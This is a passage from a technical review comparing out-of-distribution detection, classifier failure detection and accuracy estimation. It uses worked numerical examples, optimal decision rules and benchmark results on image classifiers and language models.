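Rozumnyi and colleagues tested several lists of outside names on Fi-ImageNet-1k with eight such models. The average FPR95 was 74.6% with names from a general dictionary and 58.6% with close relatives of each ImageNet class supplied by a language model. With the true names of the OOD objects, it fell to 13.8%, and the best model reached 6.0%. The models' features therefore separate most of the OOD images from the ID ones, but the detector lacks advance knowledge of what the OOD images show.

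Independently of Li and colleagues, Balachandran found a similar gap in 19 correctly constructed tests on documents, text and images. A linear classifier trained with ID and OOD examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without OOD examples closed the gap. On memos, one of the document classes, the classifier's AUROC was 0.985, compared with 0.937 for the best detector without OOD examples.

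This gap overstates how much a better detector could gain. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, point out that a classifier trained on examples from an OOD dataset may learn to recognise that dataset rather than unfamiliar inputs in general. They trained a linear detector on ID and OOD features, then tested it on new images from the same OOD dataset and on an OOD dataset not used in training. For ImageNet classifiers, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on the same dataset to 0.92 on the new one, compared with 0.89 for a score that uses no OOD data. For CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.95 to 0.75, below the 0.81 of the score that uses no OOD data.

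Li and colleagues used the same kind of trained classifier as the upper limit for feature-based detectors. Lee and Kang's result makes that limit unrealistic but strengthens the main argument, because training a detector on real OOD examples may do little to help it detect other kinds of OOD input. Lee and Kang also found that tuning a single constant on a separate OOD validation dataset, as OpenOOD allows, did not inflate the results.

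Li and colleagues report that outlier exposure also clearly lowers accuracy on in-distribution images, but with the same type of network and the same outliers, Zhang and colleagues measured only a small drop on CIFAR-10, from 95.1% to 94.6%. The main drawback is therefore lower accuracy on covariate-shifted images.

The argument about epistemic uncertainty shows that it shrinks with more data, but AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked. If a line through the origin is fitted to n noisy points at x = 1, with noise variance σ², its prediction has variance σ²/n at x = 1 and 9σ²/n at the unfamiliar x = 3. Both variances vanish as n grows, but the second is always nine times the first, so ranking by variance works equally well at every n. Li and colleagues' experiment used MSP after averaging over possible parameters, and a vanishing epistemic part can no longer influence that ranking. Their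 result doesn't rule out using the epistemic part alone as a score, although that part still measures uncertainty about the label, not whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

### Language models trained on much of the web

*AP-OOD* (2026) points out that many OOD scores assume a classifier. But a large language model has no fixed list of classes, and its training set is usually not public. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) adds that training on broad collections of web text has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and OOD inputs.

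Almost no long prompt appears word for word in the training data, but most prompts resemble text that the training sources could have produced. Defining out-of-distribution inputs as those absent from the training data is therefore of little help, and researchers have used other definitions.

One option is to define in-distribution (ID) data by the application. AP-OOD gives the example of a cooking recipe given to a model trained to summarise news articles. Recipes are surely common on the web, so the recipe is OOD only relative to those articles. AP-OOD detects such inputs from the model's internal vectors for individual tokens. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), fine-tuning a language model on the ID data can improve detection. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* also has the user choose a domain. It trains a small additional model on the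 language model's internal activity to flag inputs from outside that domain.

Even after choosing a domain, evaluators must decide whether inputs with covariate shift count as OOD. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training data came from many genres, and the data they treated as OOD included SNLI, a set of sentence pairs based on image captions. All four logit-based scores classified at least 95% of SNLI as ID. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART can still answer correctly, and these inputs would be ID under OpenOOD's definition.

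Another solution is to train a model on data that researchers control completely. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model only on simple generated stories without spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be OOD. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features. Text with a typo in every word activated almost 30% more of these features than normal text did. Their OOD score adds the autoencoder's reconstruction error to a penalty for activating rare features.

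Suresh and colleagues also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The typos made the questions harder for the models, but these drops in accuracy do not show that typos lie outside the training distribution, since the models were trained on web data, which contains many typos.

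When the training data are public, researchers can search them. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) checks whether short word sequences in the outputs of OLMo and Pythia, two families of open models, occur in their training data. Researchers could search for prompts in the same way, though a phrase that is absent from the data may still have many paraphrases there. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and text, measures overlap with the training data of open models to support its claim that its images are OOD. GPT-4o's accuracy was 93% on the ID examples, 58% on one set of OOD examples and 42% on a harder OOD set. Its training data are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that the two OOD sets were OOD for it.

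In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) treat an image as OOD for a model if that model does not recognise it. For a vision-language model, they measure how strongly each of 2,000 ordinary images matches any phrase in a list of 553 concepts, and set a threshold that about 95% of these images fall below. A test image counts as recognised if its match with the name of the concept it shows exceeds this threshold. Across 37 models, recognition ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 images and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset. Average recognition on the full set was lower for models released in 2025 (72.5%) than for those released in 2024 (74.6%).

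This definition requires no access to training data, but it moves OOD detection closer to measuring the model's ability. A concept the model learned badly counts as OOD even if it appeared often in training, and the model can be credited with recognising a concept it never saw if it can infer it from the name. Luo and colleagues' measure is therefore closer to Guérin and colleagues' scope, the set of inputs on which a model is right, than to a training distribution.

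The inputs may also be familiar while something else has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes changes in the task rule, prompting style and interface to outside tools among the shifts a language model can face. For example, an assistant may receive an ordinary request to delete a file after its operator has connected it to a system where deletion is permanent. A detector that examines only the wording of the request would detect nothing unusual.

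Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, avoid the question of what counts as OOD for a language model. They treat next-token prediction as classification, with each token in the vocabulary as a class, so they can apply OOD scores designed for classifiers. They use these scores to detect hallucinations in reasoning tasks, and therefore judge the scores by whether the model's answer is wrong, not by where the prompt came from.

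## Why doing well at one task does not imply doing well at another

An OOD score may also be good at finding wrong answers, and a failure detector may also estimate average accuracy well, but the task definitions don't guarantee either. Even on a batch of ten inputs, results on the three tasks can differ greatly.

### Ten inputs and five scores

Suppose a classifier receives eight familiar inputs (from the training distribution) and two inputs of a new class. It labels six of the familiar inputs correctly and is certain to mislabel the new-class inputs, so its true accuracy is 60%. The table shows five invented confidence scores for the same ten outputs. The mean of each score is the accuracy estimate.

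| Score | Familiar and correct (6 inputs) | Familiar and wrong (2 inputs) | New class and wrong (2 inputs) | Mean | Failure AUROC | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95.4% | 1 | 0.875 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 74% | 0.75 | 1 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% | 0 | 0.125 |
| E | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 60% | 1 | 1 |

Score A resembles Model A from the stock-market example. It is perfectly calibrated and its mean equals the accuracy, but it gives every input the same value, so both AUROCs are 0.5. A developer who knew the accuracy could assign this score without looking at any inputs. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that this notion of calibration can be cheated, unlike proper scoring rules such as the Brier score.

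The failure AUROC compares each of the six correct outputs with each of the four wrong ones, and Score B orders all 24 pairs correctly. The OOD AUROC compares each of the eight familiar inputs with each of the two new-class inputs, which makes 16 pairs. Score B ranks the familiar input higher in the 12 pairs where its output is correct and ties the other four, so the OOD AUROC is (12 + 2)/16 = 0.875. The mean score is (6 × 0.99 + 4 × 0.90)/10 = 95.4%, which overstates the 60% accuracy by 35.4 percentage points. Changing every 0.90 to 0.01 would lower the mean to 59.8% and leave both AUROCs unchanged.

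Score C ranks all 16 OOD pairs correctly because it gives every familiar input a higher score than every new one. Of the 24 failure pairs, it correctly ranks the 12 that involve a new-class input and ties on the 12 that involve a familiar error. Ties count as half, so its failure AUROC is (12 + 6)/24 = 0.75. Its mean overestimates accuracy by 14 points because the two familiar errors get the same 0.9 as the correct outputs.

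The mean of score D equals the accuracy exactly, even though D ranks every wrong output above every correct one. Its errors cancel because it is too high by a total of 3.6 on the four wrong outputs and too low by the same total on the six correct ones. Garg and colleagues explain that ATC estimates depend on a similar cancellation.

Score E succeeds at every task, so the tasks do not conflict on this batch, but a perfect result on one does not determine the results on the others. The two AUROCs are partly linked because both include the 12 pairs of a correct output and a new-class input. Any score that ranks all of those pairs correctly has an OOD AUROC of at least 0.75 and a failure AUROC of at least 0.5, however badly it ranks the familiar errors.

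### Unfamiliar inputs that the classifier gets right

Now suppose that two of the six correctly classified inputs are blurred, and that the experimenters count blurred inputs as OOD. A perfect OOD detector rejects four inputs, the two blurred ones and the two of the new class. It discards two correct outputs and catches only two of the four errors. Four of the six outputs it accepts are correct (67%). If the experimenters counted the blurred inputs as ID instead, the perfect OOD detector would accept eight outputs, of which six are correct (75%). A perfect failure detector accepts the same six correct outputs under either definition.

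Guérin and colleagues describe the two kinds of mistake in terms from safety engineering. Rejecting correct outputs makes the system less available, and accepting wrong outputs on familiar inputs makes it less safe. They also argue that a monitor should not have to accept training examples that the network misclassifies, because the network's internal representation of such an example is probably unlike those of other examples in its class. A perfect OOD detector has to accept these examples, because training data is in-distribution by definition.

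With the blurred inputs counted as OOD, no score can be perfect at both tasks. Perfect failure detection requires both blurred inputs to score above both familiar errors, but perfect OOD detection requires them to score below. These four pairs are among the 24 that each AUROC now counts, so a score that is perfect at one task can reach at most 20/24, or 0.83, at the other. The new labels alone lower score B's OOD AUROC from 0.875 to 0.58, while its failure AUROC remains 1.

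### The best possible rule for each task

Better scores cannot remove the difference, because the ideal rules for failure detection and OOD detection depend on different quantities. Zhu and colleagues derive each rule from the cost of its mistakes. For failure detection, accepting a wrong output costs 1, accepting a correct one costs nothing, and rejecting any output costs c, a number between 0 and 1. The risk to minimise, averaged over ID inputs, is

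c · P(reject) + P(accept and wrong).

For a given input x, rejecting costs c and accepting costs the probability that the output is wrong. If the classifier always outputs the most probable class, that probability is 1 − max P(y|x). The best policy is therefore Chow's rule:

reject x if max P(y|x) < 1 − c.

With a rejection cost of 0.2, the decision to accept or reject a prediction depends only on whether the top class probability reaches 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether the probability exceeds 0.88 or 0.96. But an accuracy estimate that averages these probabilities would rise by eight percentage points if every input had a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.88.

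For OOD detection, let π be the share of ID inputs in the test data. The risk is the chance of rejecting an ID input or accepting an OOD one:

π · P(reject | ID) + (1 − π) · P(accept | OOD).

At a given x, the choice depends on how common such an input is in each group. With p(x|ID) and p(x|OOD) as the two densities, the best policy is

reject x if p(x|ID) / p(x|OOD) < (1 − π)/π.

Chow's rule depends on the labels but not on how common an input is, while the opposite is true of the density-ratio rule.

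### Two bell curves and a flat background

A one-dimensional example shows how much the two rules can differ. Suppose each input is a single number x and the two classes are equally likely. Their inputs follow normal distributions centred on −2 and +2, each with a variance of 1. OOD inputs are spread uniformly from −10 to 10, half of the test inputs are ID, and rejecting an input incurs a loss of 0.2. Chow's rule then accepts inputs whose top class probability is at least 0.8, and the density-ratio rule accepts those with a ratio of at least 1.

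| | x = 0 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Top class probability | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| Chow's rule | reject | accept |
| ID density | 0.054 | 0.000000003 |
| OOD density | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Density ratio | 1.08 | 0.00000006 |
| Density-ratio rule | accept | reject |

At x = 0 the two classes are equally likely, so any prediction has a 50% chance of being correct, but ID inputs are slightly more common there than OOD inputs. At x = 8 an ID input would almost certainly belong to the right-hand class, but ID inputs hardly ever occur there.

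The two rejection regions do not overlap. Chow's rule rejects inputs between −0.35 and 0.35, and the density-ratio rule rejects those below −3.66 or above 3.66. Among ID inputs, Chow's rule rejects 4.0% and catches 58% of the errors. The density-ratio rule rejects 4.8% and catches practically none, because the inputs it rejects all lie far from the class boundary. Among OOD inputs, Chow's rule rejects only 3.5%, while the density-ratio rule rejects 63%.

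The rankings are less sharply opposed. The top class probability has a failure AUROC of 0.96 on the ID inputs. Its OOD AUROC is only 0.20, because it rises with distance from the midpoint and most OOD inputs lie further out than the ID ones. The density ratio has an OOD AUROC of 0.84 and a failure AUROC of 0.88. Most errors occur near the midpoint, where ID inputs are less common than at the class centres, so the ratio tends to rank errors low, but a threshold of 1 is too low to reject them. An OOD score can therefore have a good failure AUROC and still catch no errors at the chosen threshold.

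*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) shows that the best score for failure detection is also a density ratio, but one that compares correct outputs with wrong ones. The result relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all rules that wrongly reject the same share of one group, thresholding the ratio of the two groups' densities wrongly accepts the fewest members of the other. The best failure score is therefore p(x|correct)/p(x|wrong), which ranks inputs in the same order as their probability of being classified correctly.

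This suggests a way to adapt the Mahalanobis score to failure detection. Heng and Soh compute one score from the training examples that the classifier gets right and subtract another computed from those it gets wrong. They prove that the difference is the best possible failure score if the features of each group follow a bell-shaped distribution. Like networks trained to predict errors, the method needs misclassified training examples, which are often scarce.

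### Labels, losses and noise

The density ratio does not depend on the labels, so it cannot determine accuracy. In the bell-curve example, the classifier is right on 97.7% of the ID inputs. If the OOD inputs belong to a new class, it is wrong on all of them, and its accuracy on the whole test set is 49%. Under covariate shift, where x has the same relation to the two classes in the OOD inputs as in the ID ones, its accuracy is 98%. The inputs, the density ratios and the classifier's confidences are identical in both cases. Average confidence therefore gives an estimate of 98% in both, which is almost exactly right under covariate shift but 49 points too high when the OOD inputs belong to a new class.

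Whether Chow's rule is wrong to accept an input at x = 8 also depends on the labels. Such an input is about 16 million times more likely to be OOD than ID. Under covariate shift, the classifier's output is almost certainly right, so the density-ratio rule rejects the input needlessly. Under new-class shift, the output is almost certainly wrong, but Chow's rule accepts the input because it minimises risk only over ID inputs.

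Assigning different losses to different errors changes the best failure rule but not the density-ratio rule. Suppose the right-hand class consists of ill patients and the left-hand class of healthy ones, and that a missed illness has a loss of 5 while a false alarm still has a loss of 1. The best failure rule now rejects inputs between −0.79 and 0.35, because it accepts a verdict of "healthy" only when the probability of illness is at most 4%.

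Uncertainty estimation can also have a narrower aim than finding likely errors. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) consider regret, the part of a model's expected loss that the best possible predictor would avoid. An unavoidable error, such as a wrong guess about a coin toss, involves no regret. They built a regression problem with one input variable and three regions of interest. In the first region the true curve oscillates quickly with little noise, in the second training data are scarce, and in the third the noise is large.

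In this problem, each task rejects the 20% of inputs that its own ideal score ranks worst. To minimise expected loss, the model should reject the noisy region; to minimise regret, it should reject inputs where the model's curve is far from the true one; and for OOD detection, it should reject the region with little training data. Every quantity in the problem is known exactly, so poor estimation cannot explain the disagreement. An epistemic score that does well at OOD detection may therefore be a poor guide to where more training would help.

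### When one score serves two tasks

Uncertainty estimation also provides a way to estimate accuracy when the confidences are calibrated on the test distribution. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) proves that average confidence is then an unbiased estimate of accuracy, meaning it is right on average over many test sets, and that its error approaches zero as the test set grows.

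The estimate can still be off for a particular set of outputs. If 100 outputs each have a calibrated confidence of 0.8, the number of correct ones varies by chance, and accuracy typically differs from 80% by about four percentage points. With 10,000 outputs, the typical difference is 0.4 points. Kivimäki and colleagues use this variation to derive confidence intervals for the estimate. They point out that researchers usually test accuracy estimators on thousands of inputs, while people who monitor a deployed model often need an estimate from a few hundred.

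Good calibration on familiar inputs does not guarantee a good accuracy estimate when a batch also contains new classes. In the batch of ten, the model classifies six of the eight familiar inputs correctly, so a confidence of 0.75 on each would be perfectly calibrated for those eight. If the two new-class inputs also get 0.75, the estimated accuracy is 75%, which is 15 points above the true accuracy of 60%.

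Calibration on the test distribution doesn't ensure a good ranking either, as Score A shows. Ensuring one requires the stronger condition that the confidence for every input x equals the probability that the output for that particular x is right. Heng and Soh prove that, under this condition, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) gives the best possible failure ranking. The mean MSP also estimates accuracy correctly, so one score would solve both tasks. Developers can't check this condition directly because they would need many labels for the same input.

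Failure detection and OOD detection are more similar under pure new-class shift, where every OOD input is an error. They become the same task if the classifier also makes no mistakes on ID inputs. If the classifier in the batch of ten got all eight ID inputs right, its only errors would be on the two new-class inputs. Every score's failure AUROC would then equal its OOD AUROC, and accuracy would equal the share of ID inputs, 80%.

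A perfect OOD detector can help to estimate accuracy under pure new-class shift even when the classifier gets some familiar inputs wrong. Here it marks eight of the ten inputs as familiar. If the classifier is right on 75% of familiar inputs in labelled validation data, the estimate is 0.8 × 75% = 60%, which matches the true accuracy. This works only if the familiar inputs are as hard as those in the validation data, and it doesn't identify which two familiar inputs the classifier gets wrong.

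The best scores for failure detection and OOD detection can also agree because of where the OOD inputs happen to lie. Suppose the OOD inputs in the bell-curve example come from a third class, centred on 0 with a variance of 1, instead of the flat background. The density ratio is then 0.14 at x = 0 and about 600,000 at x = 8, so the density-ratio rule now rejects x = 0 and accepts x = 8, as Chow's rule does. The ratio and MSP both rise with distance from the midpoint, so they rank inputs in the same order, and MSP is the best possible OOD score here. Its OOD AUROC rises from 0.20 to 0.86, although the classifier and the ID data are unchanged. The two rules still have different thresholds, since the density-ratio rule rejects everything between −1.34 and 1.34.

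Zhu and colleagues use a similar picture to explain why MSP is a strong baseline for both tasks. In their illustration, unfamiliar inputs lie both between the two classes and beyond them. MSP is low between the classes, where misclassified inputs also lie, so it can detect both kinds of input there, but it fails to detect the unfamiliar inputs beyond the classes.

Many detectors use only the ID density. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that this gives the best possible ranking if the OOD inputs are uniformly distributed, because the denominator of the ratio is then constant. The flat background meets this condition. With the third class in the middle, the ID density still ranks x = 0 far above x = 8, although x = 8 should now rank higher.

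A new class can also make MSP rank inputs backwards. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to how a classifier divides all the probability among the classes it was trained on. Suppose one photograph has a 45% chance of showing a cat, a 45% chance of showing a dog and a 10% chance of showing an airplane. For another, the chances are 9%, 1% and 90%. An ideal classifier trained only on cats and dogs leaves out the airplane and rescales the rest, so its top probability is 50% for the first photograph and 90% for the second. An MSP threshold between those values would reject the first photograph, although it probably shows a cat or dog, and accept the second, which probably shows an airplane.

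Narasimhan and colleagues prove that the best OOD rule in this setting rejects an input when its top probability exceeds a limit that varies from input to input. Computing that limit requires the probability of the known classes when the new class is also a possibility, and a classifier that has never seen the new class cannot learn that probability from its training data.

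## What happened when methods were tested on another task

Whether a score built for one task also works on another depends on what real networks learn and which inputs they receive, so it is partly an empirical question. Since 2022 several groups have tested this, mostly by using OOD scores and calibration methods to find a classifier's errors. Researchers routinely run the opposite test, using MSP to detect OOD inputs, because MSP is the standard baseline. Fewer researchers have used OOD scores to estimate accuracy, and they have rarely tested accuracy estimators on single inputs.

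### OOD scores as error detectors

In 2024 Zhu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs of each, and scored their outputs on the ordinary test images, which include no new classes. They compared MSP with four OOD scores: energy; MaxLogit, which is the largest logit; ODIN, which applies temperature scaling and slightly alters the input before computing MSP; and ReAct, which clips unusually large feature values before computing a logit-based score. The table gives the failure AUROCs for four of the six combinations of network and dataset.

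| Score | ResNet110, CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet110, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.849 | 0.862 | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| MaxLogit | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.768 | 0.780 | 0.851 | 0.847 |
| ReAct | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.854 | 0.799 |
| ODIN | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.810 | 0.795 |

MSP was best in every column, even though the other scores detected OOD inputs well in the same experiments. The first network classified 73.3% of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images correctly. With a threshold that keeps 95% of the network's correct outputs, MSP lets through about 1,750 of the 2,670 errors, or about two thirds, while energy lets through about 1,960 and ODIN about 2,130.

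Energy can give a high score to an uncertain prediction. Suppose one output has logits of 10 and 9.8, and another has logits of 6 and 1. The first has an energy score of 10.6 but an MSP of only 0.55, because the two classes are almost tied. The second has an energy score of 6.0 and an MSP of 0.99. The first output has the higher energy score because its logits are larger. That ranking may be sensible for judging whether the input is familiar, but the first prediction is little better than a guess between the two classes.

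Training methods designed to improve OOD detection also failed to help detect wrong predictions. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-100, the failure AUROC was 0.838 after outlier exposure and 0.796 after LogitNorm, which keeps the logit vector at a fixed length during training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that learning to separate ID inputs from outliers compresses the confidence scores on ID inputs, so the scores of correct and wrong predictions overlap more. They found a similar pattern on ImageNet with two other networks.

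A 2026 comparison on video largely confirms the result. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* tested classifiers that recognise human actions from video and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves between frames. MSP had a clearly higher failure AUROC than energy on three datasets, with 0.883 against 0.850 on HMDB51, 0.893 against 0.848 on HAC and 0.873 against 0.801 on Kinetics-600. On EPIC-Kitchens the two were almost equal, at 0.765 for MSP and 0.767 for energy. The ranking on HAC reversed under a different metric, because a threshold that kept 95% of the correct outputs let through 67% of the errors with MSP and 59% with energy.

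Ideas from OOD research can still improve failure detection when they are used during training. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) builds on the observation that OOD inputs tend to produce features with a smaller mean and variance than ID inputs do. During training, the method compares each example's feature mean and variance with those of examples the network has recently classified correctly, and adjusts the length of the logit vector according to how typical the example is. This is meant to keep the network from becoming extremely confident about odd training images, such as a human body with a horse's head labelled "horse". On CIFAR-100, the method lowered the AURC by more than 5% compared with the best earlier method. The feature statistics affect only training, and the confidence score at test time comes from the direction of the logit vector.

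### Calibration methods as error detectors

Calibration methods can remove most of a network's overconfidence while barely changing how well its confidence separates correct predictions from errors. Focal loss is a training loss that gives less weight to examples the network already classifies with confidence. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, it lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of ResNet110 from 0.150 to 0.057, but the failure AUROC, which measures this separation, only moved from 0.849 to 0.846. For DenseNet, the ECE fell from 0.080 to 0.014 and the failure AUROC from 0.862 to 0.861.

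Label smoothing did more harm, lowering the failure AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.814. It trains the network towards softened targets, such as 0.9 for the right class with the remainder spread over the others. Zhu and colleagues found that, during training, it considerably lowered the average confidence of correctly classified images. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, but it also narrows the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect predictions.

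*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024), a larger benchmark on ImageNet, compared 18 methods on the same type of network and also found that calibration and ranking improve separately. Temperature scaling and the Laplace approximation, which replaces the trained weights with a bell-shaped distribution around them, ranked errors about as well as the plain network. Both had a much lower calibration error, partly because they are fitted on labelled validation data.

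A score can also do better on calibration than on ranking errors. Jaeger and colleagues turned several scores into confidences using Platt scaling, which fits a curve from scores to probabilities on labelled examples. With a vision transformer, the rescaled Mahalanobis score was competitively calibrated but worse than MSP at ranking errors.

### One comparison across four research fields

Zhu and colleagues' main results concern familiar test images. Jaeger and colleagues had already run a broader comparison in 2022, using scores from misclassification detection, selective classification, uncertainty estimation and OOD detection. They trained classifiers on six datasets and tested them on familiar images, corrupted images, unseen members of known classes, and new classes. They divided the new classes into near and far, as OpenOOD does, but counted Tiny ImageNet as far.

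The metric was AURC because some methods change the classifier itself. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises the failure AUROC even though more errors reach the user. For example, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, a network that learns to predict the classifier's errors, had a better failure AUROC than MSP averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the dropout version of MSP had a lower, and therefore better, AURC on both datasets (0.067 against 0.073 on CIFAR-100). On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, ConfidNet's AURC was 0.143, more than twice the 0.062 of plain MSP.

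Each pair of figures in the table gives the AURC for MSP, then for the Mahalanobis score, using a vision transformer. The figures are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

| Training data | Familiar images | Unseen members of known classes | Corrupted images | Near new classes | Far new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 86.1 / 188 | 70.6 / 170 | – | 267 / 360 | – |
| BREEDS (ImageNet groups) | 1.89 / 4.71 | 105 / 159 | – | – | – |
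| CAMELYON (tissue) | 0.09 / 1.23 | 62.5 / 95.1 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 / 21.4 | 70.0 / 158 | 69.0 / 83.4 | 238 / 219 | 456 / 470 (house numbers); 255 / 222 (Tiny ImageNet) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 / 1.48 | – | 9.77 / 16.0 | – | 404 / 410 (house numbers); 208 / 185 (Tiny ImageNet) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.02 / 5.21 | 147 / 124 is under near new classes | – | 147 / 124 | 52.7 / 48.8 (CIFAR-10); 53.2 / 49.2 (CIFAR-100); 52.0 / 50.0 (Tiny ImageNet) |

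For SVHN, Jaeger and colleagues left some digits out of training. These digits count as new classes that are similar to the known ones, not as unseen members of known classes, which is why that row has a pointer.

On familiar images, corrupted images and unseen members of known classes, MSP had the lower AURC in all 12 comparisons. For the tests with new classes, Jaeger and colleagues removed the classifier's errors on familiar images, so the score only had to separate correctly classified familiar images from new classes. They report that OOD methods did best on far new classes. The Mahalanobis score beat MSP in five of the seven far comparisons, and MaxLogit slightly beat MSP in the other two, both with house numbers (452 against 456, and 401 against 404). The Mahalanobis score also had a lower AURC than MSP on near new classes for CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but not for iWildCam. AURC rises with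 the share of new-class images in a test, so only the two figures within a pair are comparable.

Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can make MSP perform worse. A 32-bit number cannot represent a probability extremely close to 1, so softmax rounds it to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the logits differ by more than about 17, and all such outputs then get the same MSP score. Vision transformers often produce gaps this large. On CIFAR-10, rounding affected about 82% of the transformer's outputs and lowered the failure AUROC of MSP from 0.949 to 0.859. The effect was negligible for a smaller convolutional network. Scores computed directly from logits or features avoid this problem, so a 32-bit comparison may unfairly favor them over MSP. Computing softmax with 64-bit numbers or applying temperature scaling first addresses the problem. The figures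 in the table come from 64-bit calculations.

### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector in 2022, so that a weak result could not be explained by poor OOD detection. They combined each of three ID datasets with nine OOD sets: three with new classes, three with brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three with adversarial attacks (small changes designed to fool the classifier). Testing two networks on each of the 27 combinations gave 54 scenarios. Because they knew which inputs they had labelled OOD, they could reject exactly those and count how many of the classifier's errors this caught.

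Under new-class shift, every output the perfect detector rejected was wrong, because a classifier can't output a class it wasn't trained on. But the median share of errors it caught was below 93%, and all the errors it missed were on familiar inputs. With altered images and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs.

The 93% depends on the large number of new-class inputs in these tests. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of familiar inputs. If half of 10,000 inputs belong to new classes, it makes 5,000 errors on those and 250 on the rest, and a perfect OOD detector catches 95% of all errors. If only 1% belong to new classes, it makes 100 errors on those and 495 on the rest, and the same detector catches 17%. A perfect OOD detector would therefore miss most errors in a deployment where new classes are rare.

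The brightened CIFAR-10 images described earlier show how many correct outputs an OOD detector can discard when it is used to catch errors. The network makes 63 errors per 1,000 original images and 196 per 1,000 images brightened by a factor of 2. In a set with 1,000 of each, a perfect detector that treats the brightened images as OOD rejects all of them, so it catches 196 of the 259 errors (76%) and discards 804 correct outputs. At a factor of 4, it catches 621 of 684 errors (91%) and still discards 379 correct outputs.

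Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors in all 54 scenarios on both OOD detection and finding errors, and the two rankings differed. Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest box around the training examples' features and rejects anything outside it, caught the largest share of errors but not of OOD inputs. ReAct's advantage was also clearest for errors. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, ReAct was worse than plain energy for two of the three CIFAR-100 networks, but those tests counted only errors on familiar inputs, whereas Guérin and colleagues also counted errors on OOD inputs.

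A few training examples that the network misclassifies can make the boxes in Outside-the-Box much larger. Leaving these examples out raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of rejections that were errors stayed at about 68%.

### The best OOD detector in an ImageNet benchmark

In Mucsányi and colleagues' benchmark, the Mahalanobis score came first at OOD detection and last at ranking errors on familiar images. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, with five runs per method, and tried up to 14 ways of reducing each method's output to a single uncertainty score. For the OOD test they mixed equal numbers of ordinary and corrupted ImageNet images. The corrupted images still showed known classes, so the test was for covariate shift, and all of the corrupted images would count as ID in OpenOOD.

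The Mahalanobis score had an advantage in this test because it was the only method tuned to detect these corruptions at this severity, the second of five levels. Its lead disappeared at the third level. Its first place is therefore much stronger evidence that tuning for a known shift works than that feature distances detect unfamiliar inputs in general. DDU, a related method based on feature density, had no such tuning and came last, with an OOD AUROC of 0.675.

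On familiar images, the Mahalanobis score could not separate right outputs from wrong ones. Every other method achieved an accuracy above 91%, averaged over all rejection rates, when the classifier could decline its most uncertain cases. The Mahalanobis score was also unrelated to how much human annotators disagreed about an image's label, while almost all the other methods had a rank correlation with that disagreement of between 0.37 and 0.46. Mucsányi and colleagues see this as a possible strength, since a score unaffected by ambiguity could complement one that measures it.

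The standard split of uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts produced two strongly correlated estimates. Across 12 methods on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the ImageNet training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. A developer who used the epistemic part for OOD detection and the aleatoric part for ambiguous inputs would therefore have two nearly identical rankings. By contrast, the Mahalanobis score and the plain network's uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.15. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests, the epistemic part also had no consistent advantage over the aleatoric part under distribution shift. Both studies used networks trained on fairly large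 datasets, and the two parts may differ more when training data are scarce.

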